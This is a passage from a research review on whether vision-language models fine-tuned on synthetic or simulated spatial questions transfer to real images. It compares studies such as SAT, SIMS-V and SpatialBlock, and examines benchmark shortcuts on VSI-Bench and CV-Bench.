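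Transfer is easier in this task than from CLEVR to VQA v2, because "top left" means exactly the same thing in the synthetic and photographic answer keys. Much of what the models learned may have been where one region ends and the next begins, and a model that could already find the person in a photograph would need to learn little else. Before fine-tuning, the models often placed objects from the middle row in the top or bottom row. Fine-tuning made Qwen2-VL almost equally accurate across the grid on the synthetic pictures, and on the photographs it also helped most where the model had been weakest.

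CLIP's failure shows that pretraining on images and text doesn't guarantee transfer. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest that CLIP's design may be responsible, because it encodes the picture and the text separately before comparing them. Their training pictures also allowed a shortcut. Each had only one object, so a model could ignore the object's name and report where the shape was. The COCO photographs contain seven objects on average, so the model has to find the named one. When Rizzoli and colleagues added three or more other shapes to each training picture, CLIP's accuracy stayed at chance even on synthetic pictures with a single shape. It apparently could not learn the task when it had to use the name.

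The VLMs could have learned the same shortcut, but they were already able to find a named object, and evidently they mostly kept that ability. Adding three other shapes to their training pictures raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on photographs from 42 to 54 percent but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 65 to 60 percent.

### Did 161,000 photo questions really do harm?

Training on the full set of photo questions made all four VLMs worse. Rizzoli and colleagues attribute this to noise and bias in the data, and conclude that balance and quality matter more than quantity. Objects in COCO photographs are often near the center, so a model can do fairly well by answering "center" too often.

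This could explain the results for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. They mostly gave valid answers, but their accuracy reached 50 percent only for objects in the center. Before fine-tuning, CLIP answered "center" every time and scored 22 percent on the photographs, so a model that always gives that answer scores roughly 22 percent. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL scored close to that, at 26 and 20 percent.

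Bias is a weaker explanation for the other two collapses. LLaVA-NeXT produced empty answers, and Molmo repeated "center", "right" and "left" until its answer was invalid. Every training example had one of nine valid answers, so even a model that had learned only the most common one should have scored well above zero. Empty and endless answers look more like a fault in training. Rizzoli and colleagues used the same settings for both datasets, including a learning rate of 0.0001 and up to ten passes through the data. Each pass through the larger set had 124 times as many examples, so settings that suited 1,296 pictures may have damaged the models. CLIP learned as much from the full set as from the balanced one, so the photographs' labels must have been of some use.

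The smaller photograph set differed from the full one in size and balance, so it is unclear which difference improved its results. Training on 1,296 photo questions picked at random, without balancing them, would help separate the two. So would repeating the full training with a lower learning rate. Until someone runs these tests, the collapse is poor evidence that synthetic pictures are better than photographs.

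### Simulated homes

Two larger projects went beyond finding one object in a grid and used simulated homes to train models to answer a range of spatial questions. Both generated furnished rooms with a program called ProcTHOR and took the answers from the simulator's record of every object's position.

In *SAT*, Ray, Duan and colleagues (2024) generated 175,000 questions from about 22,000 of these scenes. About 127,000 were static questions about where objects are, which is closer, and how many there are. The other 48,000 were dynamic. Some showed two frames and asked how the camera or an object had moved. Others asked which way to turn to face an object, what would happen after a given movement, or whether something would be on the left for a person standing at a marked spot. During fine-tuning, Ray and colleagues mixed in some of the original training data to help the models retain what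 they had already learned.

The table gives percent accuracy on real images before and after this training. CV-Bench and BLINK are existing benchmarks, and the last row covers 150 questions that Ray and colleagues had experts write about real images.

| Questions about real images | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-Video-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the picture (CV-Bench) | 46.6 → 89.7 | 77.0 → 81.2 |
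| Depth (CV-Bench) | 53.0 → 80.7 | 71.3 → 88.2 |
| Distance between objects (CV-Bench) | 47.8 → 73.0 | 54.7 → 79.3 |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 58.2 → 61.5 | 59.3 → 66.2 |
| Depth (BLINK) | 56.4 → 76.6 | 55.6 → 66.1 |
| Other spatial relations (BLINK) | 69.9 → 72.7 | 75.5 → 73.4 |
| Camera movement (BLINK) | 45.1 → 44.4 | 39.1 → 48.1 |
| Dynamic questions | 41.6 → 54.9 | 53.5 → 63.4 |

Both models improved greatly on questions about depth and distance, but not on those about other spatial relations or camera movement. BLINK's other spatial relations include "looking away" and "surrounding", which never occur in the simulated questions. On camera movement, both models still scored below the roughly 56 percent that a model would get by always answering "moved right". Ray and colleagues suspect that the image encoder barely captures small camera movements. If so, more training questions would not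 help unless training also changed the encoder.

On real images, accuracy on the dynamic questions improved much less than average accuracy did. Each dynamic question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 percent. LLaVA-1.5 started below that, and with only 150 questions, its final 54.9 percent is too close to 50 to rule out guessing. LLaVA-Video's 63.4 percent is more clearly above chance. On simulated dynamic questions, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 51.1 to 87.7 percent, so it learned the task well in the simulator, but little of this was apparent on real images.

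The simulated questions also improved LLaVA-1.5 more than two sets of questions about real photographs did. Ray and colleagues generated 225,000 static questions by estimating depth in photographs and combining the estimates with bounding boxes around objects. Training on these raised the model's average CV-Bench score from 51.7 to 54.5 percent. A second set of 200,000 questions, based on human judgments of spatial relations, raised it to 55.9 percent. The static simulated questions alone raised it to 66.4 percent.

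The estimated answers contained errors that a simulator avoids. For example, the rectangle around a lake may include a patch in front of a tree even though most of the lake is behind the tree. On this evidence, correct answers helped more than realistic pictures. But the comparison somewhat favors the simulator, because its question types match CV-Bench's more closely than human judgments about "touching" do. On Visual Spatial Reasoning, where people supplied the answers, the full simulated training added only 4.5 points.

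The other project, *SIMS-V* (Brown, Ray and colleagues, 2025), extended this approach to video. The researchers recorded clips of up to three minutes from a simulated camera touring homes of three to eight rooms. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 25,000 questions of only three types: the distance in meters between two objects, an object's direction from a given viewpoint, and the order in which objects appear. They tested it on VSI-Bench, which uses videos of real places and has eight types of question. The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer to each type of question.

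| Question type | In training? | Before | After | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of appearance | yes | 31.9 | 58.3 | 25.2 |
| Distance in meters | yes | 15.2 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Direction | yes | 42.4 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| Which object is closer | no | 44.1 | 53.8 | 25.1 |
| Room size | no | 24.1 | 38.1 | 33.1 |
| Route planning | no | 33.5 | 35.1 | 28.4 |
| Number of objects | no | 49.7 | 46.5 | 62.1 |
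| Object size | no | 46.9 | 41.2 | 29.9 |

The improvement in order of appearance is large and hard to explain by guessing. The 20-point gain in distance is less impressive, because the model ended up only 3 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. It may largely have learned what distances are plausible in a home. On direction, the model still did no better than if it had always given the most common answer, even though direction was one of the three question types it had trained on.

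Brown and colleagues checked for such effects with a second version of VSI-Bench that leaves out many of the questions a model can answer without the video. The average gain was nearly the same, 7.7 points instead of 8.4, and distance still improved by 16 points. They take this as evidence that the model learned to use the video. But the gain for direction fell to 1.3 points, and route planning got slightly worse.

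Scores on object size and counting also fell, though neither task was in this training set. Brown and colleagues attribute some of the losses to forgetting, since they trained only on simulated questions and didn't mix in older data as Ray and colleagues did. But forgetting can't be the only problem with counting, because the model's counting score on real videos fell by 22.4 points even when they trained it on 5,000 simulated counting questions with open-ended answers. They suggest that the simulated questions covered a wider range of objects than VSI-Bench does.

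Counting was also a problem in a more recent study. In *FlowBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture and asked what would be true after an object moved, such as whether it would then be left of something else. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on simulated homes and tested it on photographs of robots' tabletops. Overall accuracy on the photographs rose from 42.7 to 59.6 percent, and accuracy on "left" and "right" rose from 52.2 to 70.3 percent. Accuracy on counting questions rose from 24.5 to 57.3 percent in simulation but fell from 38.2 to 29.5 percent on the photographs. Two other fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. This may be because the models learned how many objects a simulated scene usually contains, which would mislead them on a tabletop.

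The training scenes needn't resemble homes at all. *SpatialBlock* (2026) reports that VLMs fine-tuned on 15,000 synthetic block-stacking problems, and no pictures of real scenes, did better on benchmarks of real scenes than several models specially trained for spatial questions. This is striking given the argument from Rochester, since the training scenes were themselves a blocks world.

### The same synthetic score can hide different real ones

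Studies use "synthetic" to describe more than rendered scenes. *VisionFoundry* (2026) uses pictures that image generators made from written descriptions. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added artificial rain, snow, fog, darkness, blur and other damage to real videos of driving and daily life. Their experiments therefore test whether a model can transfer from artificial bad conditions to natural ones, and provide little evidence about transfer from rendered worlds.

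Even so, one of their results matters for training on synthetic data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on up to 30,924 questions about the damaged videos, then tested it on 1,716 questions about driving at night or in real rain, snow and fog. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, and the number of passes through the training data.

| Learning rate | Passes | Artificial damage | Real conditions |
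| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 76.7% |
| 0.0003 | 0.5 | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| 0.0003 | 2 | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The last two rows have almost the same accuracy on artificial damage, but differ by 6.8 points on real conditions, or about 117 questions. Fine-tuning improved the model with one setting and made it worse with the other. Anyone choosing between the two by synthetic score would have picked the worse one. He and colleagues suggest that the higher learning rate overfitted the model to the artificial conditions.

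As with the neuro-symbolic system in the CLOSURE experiments, researchers couldn't tell from the score on familiar data which version of the model would transfer. Part of the apparent failure of synthetic data may therefore be due to poorly chosen training settings. Researchers can avoid this by checking the model on a small set of real examples during training, but they then need a separate real set for the final test.

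### Why pretraining might help

These models probably improved because they could already recognize real objects. A VLM was trained on many photographs of kettles and stoves, with text about them. If it can already locate both objects but doesn't reliably turn their positions into the answer "left", fine-tuning only needs to teach that step, and plain shapes or simulated furniture can teach it as well as photographs can. In MAC, only the picture encoder had been trained on photographs. The rest of the model had to learn from CLEVR how words relate to the encoder's output, and CLEVR could not teach it what "kettle" refers to.

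*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It uses pictures of red and blue dots in which the red dots form the same pattern as the blue ones, but moved, turned or resized. One question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open VLMs scored 47 to 52 percent on the tasks, which is about chance.

Gazak and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a property of the picture from the numbers inside the models. Probes on the image encoders found the correct direction 83 to 85 percent of the time, and probes on the last layer of the language models still distinguished left from right 80 to 86 percent of the time. So the information was still present in the last layer, but the models failed to use it in their answers.

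Fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples raised the VLMs' accuracy to roughly that of much larger commercial models. The probes' accuracy on the image encoders changed by less than one point, so the encoders hadn't become noticeably better at representing direction. Nearly all of the gain came from changes to the earlier layers of the language model. Training only the last few layers recovered at most 17 percent of the gain. The fine-tuned models' written descriptions of the pictures were still wrong.

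The probes on the encoders were much less accurate for rotation, at 57 to 78 percent, than for movement and size, at 97 to 100 percent. Training on rotation questions alone left the models at chance on rotation, as we would expect if fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use information it already has. The models' learning was also narrow, since training on dots in an ordinary grid did not help them with questions that used circular coordinates. On BLINK, which uses real images, Gazak and colleagues found a gain of 4.4 points.

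If transfer depends on what a model learned in pretraining, fine-tuning should work less well when it overwrites that knowledge. Two results fit this. Ray and colleagues found that training on simulated homes alone helped on real images, but mixing in some of the original training data helped more. In GRAPE-Bench, which uses damaged videos, the worst result on real data came from a high learning rate and two passes through the training data, which would change the model a lot.

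But pretraining isn't enough. CLIP gained nothing from training on Rizzoli and colleagues' shapes. LXMERT was also pretrained on images and text, and it still did poorly on photographs after training on CLEVR. It may have lost useful knowledge during that training, or its pretraining may have been too limited. Zhang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which.

The most direct test would be to give the same synthetic training to two versions of a VLM, one with an ordinary image encoder and one with an encoder trained only on rendered images. If the ordinary encoder's earlier training on real objects explains the transfer, the second version should learn the synthetic task but improve much less on photographs. In a similar experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues found that pretrained networks generalized "same" and "different" far better than networks trained from scratch, but their networks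 didn't have to interpret questions.

Researchers could also test this explanation by using probes on photographs before any fine-tuning. If it is right, gains should be large for question types where a probe can find the answer but the model can't give it, and small where the probe fails too. *SpaRRTa* (2026) reports part of such a test. Probes trained on spatial relations in rendered scenes, then on photographs of Lego objects, did better on the photographs than probes trained only on the photographs. This suggests that the image encoders represent some relations similarly in rendered and real pictures, but it doesn't show that a VLM's gains come from learning to use them.

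An easier check would be to fine-tune a model on the same synthetic questions and answers with the pictures blanked out. Any improvement on real images would have to come from learning the format of the answers or which answers are common. In SIMS-V, for example, this would show how much of the 20-point gain in judging distance came from learning how far apart things usually are in a home.

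## Do gains on one spatial benchmark carry over to others?

Training in simulated homes improved VLMs on real images, but mainly on the kinds of questions they had trained on. The simulated images may cause this limit, or fine-tuning on a fixed set of spatial questions may produce narrow gains whatever the images look like. If models trained on real video improve just as narrowly, the simulated images can't be the whole problem.

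### What VSI-Bench measures

Much of the evidence comes from VSI-Bench, the test used for SIMS-V. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced the benchmark with more than 5,000 questions about videos. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos come from three collections of scanned real rooms. Each scan includes a 3D record of the room and its objects, so a program can compute the answers, much as CLEVR's generator computes them from a scene graph.

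The questions about direction, route, order of appearance and which object is closer are multiple choice. Questions about counts, distances and sizes need a numerical answer, which can earn partial credit. The scoring program divides the error by the true value and compares the result with ten limits, from 5 to 50 percent in steps of 5. The score is the share of limits that this relative error stays under.

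This rule rewards a model for knowing typical sizes. Sofas in VSI-Bench average 181 centimeters in length. A model that gives this answer for a 200-centimeter sofa, without looking at it, is off by 9.5 percent. That error is under nine of the ten limits, so the model scores 0.9.

People average 79.2 out of 100 on the whole benchmark, but only 60.4 on object size and 45.9 on room size. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B scores 73.8 on object size before any spatial fine-tuning. This is probably because it has learned more about the usual dimensions of furniture than people have, rather than because it is better at seeing how big things are.

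### Gains on VSI-Bench, losses elsewhere

Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 3D VQAs*, argue that fine-tuning on spatial questions encourages models to memorize the biases of one dataset. They compared specialized VLMs with their general-purpose base models. SpaceR, from the 2025 paper of the same name, gained 14.2 percent on VSI-Bench and ViLaSR gained 12.7 percent, but specialized models lost as much as 7.7 percent on other spatial benchmarks.

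These figures match the percentage-point differences between scores that Sun, Lang and colleagues (2025) published in *SpaceVista*. The relative changes are larger. SpaceR scored 43 percent above its starting score on VSI-Bench and 27 percent below its starting score on SpaceVista-Bench. Both specialized models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SpaceR | ViLaSR |
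| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 32.7 | 46.9 (+14.2) | 45.4 (+12.7) |
| STI-Bench | 32.1 | 37.0 (+4.9) | 31.5 (−0.6) |
| SPAR-Bench | 33.1 | 37.6 (+4.5) | 37.6 (+4.5) |
| MMSI-Bench | 31.7 | 26.1 (−5.6) | 30.2 (−1.5) |
| SpaceVista-Bench | 28.9 | 21.2 (−7.7) | 23.6 (−5.3) |

Yeh and colleagues describe a consistent decline on MMSI-Bench, STI-Bench and SpaceVista-Bench, but SpaceR improved on STI-Bench, and both models improved on SPAR-Bench. So the gains carried over to some extent, though they were at best about a third as large as on VSI-Bench.

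The loss on MMSI-Bench is also doubtful. *SpatialBlock* retested SpaceR and its base model, and both scored 27.4 percent there. The two teams' scores for SpaceR are close, and they differ mostly on the base model's score. SpaceR's gain on VSI-Bench varies between studies too, at 10.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 8.7 points in *CaMo* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It is therefore well established that SpaceR improved most on VSI-Bench, but less certain that it got worse at anything else.

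The best evidence of a real loss is from SpaceVista-Bench, which has about 1,600 questions on tiny objects, tabletops, rooms and outdoor scenes. Sun and colleagues measured the objects and looked up the dimensions of landmarks. SpaceR scored 34.9 on the indoor questions, compared with 29.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model about ten times its size. But it scored lower than the larger model on tabletops (17.3 against 20.3), outdoor scenes (19.8 against 28.0) and tiny objects (12.9 against 27.7). We would expect this pattern from a model that had specialized in rooms. The size of the loss is less reliable, because Sun and colleagues give two overall scores for the 72B model, 31.1 and 26.4.

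SpaceR learned its spatial skills mainly from real video, so rendered pictures can't explain this pattern. Sun and colleagues note that earlier spatial training sets, including SpaceR's, came primarily from scans of indoor scenes. They count about 1,200 scenes in SpaceR's dataset, averaging 159 questions each. Huang and colleagues add that about 60,000 of SpaceR's 151,000 training examples were general questions about images and videos. SpaceR's training pictures showed real rooms but covered a narrow range of scenes, and the model did badly on real tabletops.

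### How much of the gain needs the video?

A model could also improve on VSI-Bench by learning which answers are likely, which would help little on a benchmark with different scenes. Yeh and colleagues tested how much such knowledge raises scores. They averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's own answers and put the averages in the prompt of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a VLM with no spatial fine-tuning. For example, they told the model that the average room is 20.5 square meters. They compared its scores with those of VLM-3R, a model fine-tuned on spatial questions about scanned rooms. The table gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

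| Question type | 7B model | 7B with averages | 72B model | 72B with averages | VLM-3R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object size | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Room size | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Distance between objects | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The averages closed about three quarters of the gap between the 7B model and VLM-3R on object size. They helped much less with room size, where VLM-3R still led the 7B model by 0.29. A single average gives the same answer for a bathroom and a living room, so VLM-3R must have been using something in the videos. It could have been measuring the room or just recognizing what kind of room it was.

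The 7B model's rise from 0.14 to 0.61 on distance is the most striking result but also the hardest to explain. Average sizes don't reveal how far apart two particular objects are. Always giving the most common distance scores only 0.32, and people score 0.47. The model's original score was so low that it may have been using the wrong scale, which any hint about the size of a room could have corrected. But a better sense of scale would not obviously raise the score to 0.61. Until somebody reproduces this result, the object-size comparison is better evidence that knowing typical values raises VSI-Bench scores a lot.

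Giving one model averages taken from the test's answers is also somewhat unfair. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use test answers deliberately, to find out what a model could learn from a benchmark without seeing its pictures. They split the questions into five groups, fine-tune a language model on the text of four, including the correct answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has been tested. The model never receives an image or video, so any improvement must come from patterns in the questions and answers.

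This raised the language model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. The model learned almost nothing on MMMU, a benchmark of questions that require expert knowledge. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench both generate questions from templates, and Brown and colleagues found strong patterns in them. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

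A model can learn such patterns without seeing the test answers if its training questions have them too. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 training questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using other rooms from the same collections, and fine-tuned the VLM LLaVA-Video-7B on them. They tested it with and without the video, on both the original benchmark and a 2,362-question version. For that version, they had removed predictable questions, such as those about an object whose size was close to the average for its kind.

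| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with video | 36.7 | 57.1 | 20.4 |
| Original, without video | 25.9 | 44.7 | 18.8 |
| Smaller version, with video | 31.3 | 48.7 | 17.4 |
| Smaller version, without video | 20.3 | 32.0 | 11.7 |

On the original VSI-Bench, fine-tuning raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by almost as much without it. Guessing doesn't necessarily explain nearly all of the gain, because a model that has the video may use it even for answers it could have guessed. But a gain of that size is weak evidence of better vision unless somebody also tests the model without the video.

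The smaller version is a better test, though the model still gained 11.7 points on it without the video. It also contains a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2.3 percent of the easy ones.

CV-Bench's patterns matter for the earlier results from simulated homes because some of the largest gains in SAT were on CV-Bench's depth questions. But the SAT model was trained in a simulator, so it could have benefited from the pattern with books and bookcases only if the simulator's questions happened to share it. Shortcuts are more of a concern when the training and test questions come from similar rooms, as they did for VLM-3R.

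Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts by testing models' descriptions of videos separately from their answers. They asked VLMs to describe short segments of a video, including how the camera moved, without telling them the question. Another language model then answered VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions from the descriptions alone. It got 44.4 percent right with descriptions by the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 32.8 percent with descriptions by SpatialLadder, a version fine-tuned on spatial questions. Yet SpatialLadder does better than the base model when it answers VSI-Bench's questions directly.

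With descriptions by a 3B version of SpaceR, accuracy was 48.5 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that SpaceR avoided the decline because so much of its training data was general questions. The test had just 198 questions, so SpaceR's lead over the base model is only eight questions and could be chance. SpatialLadder's loss of 23 questions is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Fine-tuning on short answers may have made SpatialLadder worse at writing descriptions without making it worse at following the camera's movement.

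### Ordinary questions and puzzles in a world of blocks

None of these comparisons keeps the pictures constant while changing the questions. An experiment in *SpatialBlock* comes close, because its two training sets each had 15,000 examples showing rendered blocks. One set had ordinary questions about the direction and distance of objects. The other had three kinds of block-stacking puzzle: what a structure looks like from a given side, what it looks like after it is turned, and what results when two structures are joined.

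The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each set, then tested it on pictures of real scenes. The direction and distance tests came from SPBench and matched the ordinary training questions. MindCube requires a model to work out a whole scene from a few partial views. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training | Direction | Distance | MindCube | MMSI-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.4 | 74.1 | 39.1 | 26.1 |
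| Ordinary questions about blocks | 43.4 | 76.9 | 32.8 | 25.5 |
| Block-stacking puzzles | 31.4 | 67.4 | 49.1 | 28.1 |

Training on the ordinary questions raised accuracy on direction by 12 points, so the change from blocks in training to real scenes in the test evidently did not prevent transfer. But the same training lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on MindCube, which requires combining several views. What the model had learned about direction did not help with that and may have interfered.

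The puzzles had nearly the opposite effect. They raised accuracy by 10 points on MindCube, left it unchanged on direction, and lowered it by 6.7 points on distance. The researchers conclude that puzzles promote a more complete understanding of 3D scenes. The results only partly fit that explanation, since a model that understands the whole scene better shouldn't become worse at judging which object is closer.

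Training on a mixture of puzzles improved MindCube scores more than training on the one puzzle type that most resembles the test. MindCube often requires imagining a scene from a viewpoint turned by 90 degrees, yet a version of the model that reasons before answering scored only 38.8 percent after training on 15,000 puzzles about turned structures alone, no better than the base model. Training on the same total number of puzzles, drawn from all three types, raised the score to 45.3 percent.

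Details of the pictures also mattered. Many of the puzzles use color as a clue, for example by marking one block so that a model can follow it as the structure turns. When the researchers left these clues out, the version that answers directly scored only 41.2 percent on MindCube and lost most of its improvement.

Another comparison suggests that using rendered scenes may have done some harm after all. The researchers used the same procedure to train the model on 11,500 multiple-choice questions about real scenes from SpatialLadder's dataset. Accuracy on MindCube rose to 44.5 percent, whereas it had fallen after training on ordinary questions about blocks. The real images may explain the difference, but so may the variety of SpatialLadder's questions, which cover both single and multiple views. Training the model on the same range of questions about block scenes would help to distinguish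 between these explanations.

### Gains that did carry over

Some fine-tuned models have improved on tasks well beyond their training data. *GRAID* (Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues, 2025) generated millions of questions about photographs from three driving datasets, using only the rectangles around objects. For example, it counts a car as right of a truck if the car's rectangle lies entirely to the right of the truck's.

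Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 11B on a sample of questions from one dataset, BDD, raised its accuracy on new BDD questions from 31 to 80.7 percent and on another dataset, NuImages, from 38 to 67.1 percent. The model had never trained on NuImages, which shows different cities. But both datasets consist of street scenes photographed from vehicles, and the same program generated both answer keys, so the pictures, the questions and the standard for a correct answer changed very little.

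Elmaaroufi and colleagues also trained the model on just six kinds of question, including left, right and "how many", and it improved on most of the others. Some of these gains are too large for better spatial understanding to explain. On several yes-or-no questions about whether an object is wider than it is tall, accuracy rose by 80 points or more. The model must therefore have started at 20 percent or lower, when guessing would give about 50 percent, probably because it was not giving answers in a usable form.

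The same problem affects their results on BLINK, which contains more varied pictures. Accuracy on relative depth rose from 10.5 to 51.6 percent, but each question has two options, so the model ended near chance. The result for spatial relations is better evidence, because accuracy rose from 36.4 to 67.1 percent, clearly above chance. On NaturalBench, where the model already scored about 74 percent, fine-tuning made almost no difference.

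Zhao and colleagues started with stronger models that could already answer in the right format. In their method, a fixed copy of the model writes questions about scanned rooms, along with short programs that compute the answers from the 3D records. Another copy trains on these questions. This second copy's confidence in the correct answers shows which questions were too easy or too hard, and the next round is meant to fall between the two.

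After four rounds and 25,600 examples, Qwen3-VL-4B improved from 52.8 to 62.7 on VSI-Bench, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 56.5 to 63.3. On the smaller version of VSI-Bench, the fine-tuned models scored 56.4 and 57.0. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against shortcuts, because both scores are still higher than the best commercial model's score on the original benchmark. But that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement remained on the smaller version, because it doesn't include the base models' scores on that version.

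On five other spatial benchmarks, the gains averaged only 1.5 points for the 4B model and 1.3 for the 8B model, roughly a sixth of the improvement on VSI-Bench. Each model improved on four of the five and lost no more than a point on the remaining one, so neither had the large losses reported for SpaceR. Training with a very low learning rate, 0.000001, may have helped the models retain their existing abilities, as in the experiments with damaged videos.

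*SCOUT* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained VLMs only on single images and found a similar pattern. The 3B model improved by almost 17 points on a group of single-image benchmarks, but the training data included images or question templates from two of them, EmbSpatial and CV-Bench. The 7B model gained about 3 points on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions about video.

### Does more varied training help?

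Huang and colleagues' model, CaMo-3B, had larger gains on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They trained it on 20,000 spatial questions from the SpatialLadder and SpaceR datasets and 10,000 examples of describing a scene and the camera's movement. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 29.4 to 44.0. On three benchmarks with question types not in its training data, it improved by 5.7, 3.0 and 5.4 points.

Relative to the VSI-Bench gain, these gains are larger than those Zhao and colleagues found, which suggests that the mixture of tasks helped. But the two teams used different base models and tests. Huang and colleagues also compared CaMo-3B on these benchmarks with the untrained base model, not with a version trained on the spatial questions alone, so the gains may not come from the descriptions.

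Training on more kinds of scenes does not always produce gains that carry over to other benchmarks. Sun and colleagues created a training set of a million questions about 38,000 scenes, ranging from small objects to drone views. Ordinary fine-tuning on this set raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VSI-Bench from 32.7 to 42.0. Its score rose only from 28.9 to 29.5 on SpaceVista-Bench, which covers the same range of scales as the training set, and fell from 31.7 to 27.3 on MMSI-Bench. Errors in the training data may have limited the gains, since a manual check found that only about 83 percent of the answers were correct.

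Another explanation, from Sun and colleagues, is that similar visual patterns can mean different things at different scales, so learning about one kind of scene can interfere with learning about another. For instance, a toy car and a real car may look alike in a picture, but the real car is about fifty times as long.

To reduce this interference, the researchers gave a 3B model four small sets of extra weights, trained each set on scenes of one scale, and added a component that controls how much each set contributes. The model's score rose from 31.0 to 34.7 on SpaceVista-Bench and from 44.4 to 46.3 on VSI-Bench. But with six sets, the SpaceVista-Bench score fell to 26.7, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing among so many. If interference is the cause, collecting more questions about every kind of scene won't be enough unless the model can also select which parts of its training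 to apply to a given scene.

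## How much new data does each domain need?

Kane and colleagues predicted that every new domain would need a large new training set, and that the amount of data needed would keep growing as scenes became more complex, but they gave no numbers. Testing this requires measuring how many examples from a new domain an already trained model needs, and how fast that number rises as scenes contain more objects, more kinds of objects and more relations.

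### Counting the combinations

CLEVR has 96 kinds of object and four relations. A statement such as "a small red metal cube is left of a large blue rubber sphere" uses two kinds of object and one relation, so CLEVR allows 96 × 96 × 4 = 36,864 statements of this form. A dataset with 1,000 kinds of object and the 66 relations in Visual Spatial Reasoning would allow 1,000 × 1,000 × 66 = 66 million such statements.

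The amount of new data a model needs depends on how it learns. A model that memorizes combinations of attributes and relations needs examples of each combination, while one that learns the parts separately needs examples only of CLEVR's 15 attribute values (eight colors, three shapes, two sizes and two materials) and its four relations.

| What the model has to learn | CLEVR | Larger world | Growth |
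| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 36,864 | 66,000,000 | about 1,800 times |
| Each part separately | 19 | 1,066 | 56 times |

The difference grows with longer descriptions. A chain of three relations through four objects has 96⁴ × 4³ versions in CLEVR, or about 5.4 billion, but it still uses the same 19 parts. So the critics' prediction that the need for data will keep growing follows much more easily for a model that memorizes than for one that separates the parts.

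CLEVR's training set is big enough for both kinds of learning, at least for single relations. If scenes are equally likely to have any number of objects from three to ten, they average 41 ordered pairs, and each pair satisfies two of the four relations. The 70,000 training images contain about 5.7 million examples, or roughly 156 for each of the 36,864 combinations, so a high score on ordinary CLEVR questions can't show which way a network learned. Covering the larger world equally well, with as many examples per image, would take about 125 million images.

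Both calculations rest on assumptions that don't hold in ordinary scenes. The larger one treats every combination as equally important, though people will rarely ask about most of them. The smaller one assumes that a relation works the same way for every object, which is true in CLEVR by design. This assumption already failed for "near" in Visual Spatial Reasoning. *What's “up” with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) gives another example: a ball under a desk looks very different from a ball under water.

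They also tested whether CLIP separates relations from objects. They took the numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces for a mug on a table, subtracted those for a mug under the table, and added those for a bowl under the table. If the encoder represents "on" and "under" separately from the objects, the result should be closest to a picture of the bowl on the table, rather than under or beside it. This worked for only 9 percent of such analogies, averaged over four versions of CLIP. The same test with colors worked for 61 percent. Choosing at random would give 25 percent, so the 9 percent probably means the result usually stayed closest to the bowl picture used in the sum. On this evidence, CLIP had come much closer to separating colors from objects than to separating relations from objects.

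### What training sets of different sizes achieved

Two projects built large training sets for spatial questions and measured the results. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, assembled VSI-590K, which has 590,667 questions about real and simulated scenes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, combined existing datasets with 4.5 million new questions to make SenseNova-SI-8M. The table compares these with training sets from earlier sections. Scores are out of 100 and can be compared only within the same test.

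| Training set and model | Examples | Test | Before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arrangements of CLEVR phrases, MAC | 252 | "or" questions about CLEVR | 75.2 → 91.3 |
| Single shapes, LLaVA-OneVision | 1,296 | position in photographs | 45 → 65 |
| VSI-Bench templates with other rooms, LLaVA-Video-7B | 10,000 | VSI-Bench | 36.7 → 57.1 |
| CLEVR-Humans, FiLM | 17,817 | human questions about CLEVR | 56.6 → 75.9 |
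| SIMS-V, LLaVA-Video-7B | 25,000 | VSI-Bench | 36.0 → 44.4 |
| SAT, LLaVA-Video-7B | 175,000 | depth in CV-Bench | 71.3 → 88.2 |
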